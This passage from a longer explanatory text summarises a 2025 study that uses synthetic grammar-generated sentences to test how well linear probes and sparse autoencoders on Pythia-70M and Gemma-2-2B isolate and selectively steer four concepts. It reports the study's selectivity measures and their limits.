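Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, ran a more direct test by choosing the concepts themselves. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each with a known voice, tense, sentiment and domain. For example, a sentence could be active, past, negative and about fantasy. They could also correlate two concepts, for instance by making most sentences about science positive.

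Mueller and colleagues ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and tried to read the concepts from their activations with linear probes and several sparse autoencoders. The probes identified the concepts best until the correlation between two concepts reached about 0.9. They therefore recommend supervised methods when researchers know in advance which concepts to look for. One autoencoder variant learns from differences between the activations of two sentences, and its results stayed stable even when the two concepts were perfectly correlated in the training sentences.

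Most sparse autoencoder features were informative about only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Probes generally improved little once they had about ten features. So the autoencoders had separated the concepts from one another without giving each concept a single feature of its own.

Mueller and colleagues then tested whether they could change one concept alone. For every value of a concept, such as "positive" or "science", they took the feature that correlated with it most strongly and set that feature to five times its highest normal activation. They used probes on the model's last layer to measure how the log-odds of all the values changed. They quantified selectivity by dividing the change in the target value by the summed changes in the values of the other three concepts.

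The target's log-odds usually rose, but those of other values changed too. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the type of autoencoder and the correlation in its training data. For a domain such as science, selectivity is the target's change divided by the sum of the changes in seven other values (two voices, two tenses and three sentiments). A selectivity of 0.25 would mean that each of these changed, on average, by 57% as much as the target, and a selectivity of 0.84 would mean 17%. Choosing features by their estimated effect on the output, instead of their correlation with the concept, lowered selectivity slightly.

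The cause was each feature affecting several concepts by itself, not interactions between features. Changing two features at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every setting.

These findings don't contradict the four theorems, because a language model's middle layer doesn't meet the conditions of any of them. Setting a feature to five times its maximum may also produce activations that no sentence would produce, and even an exact linear relation between activations and concepts would only have to hold for activations that sentences do produce. The test covered only four categorical concepts in artificial sentences. Still, it shows that a feature can closely track a single concept without controlling only that concept, so high correlations are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found variables that can be changed separately.
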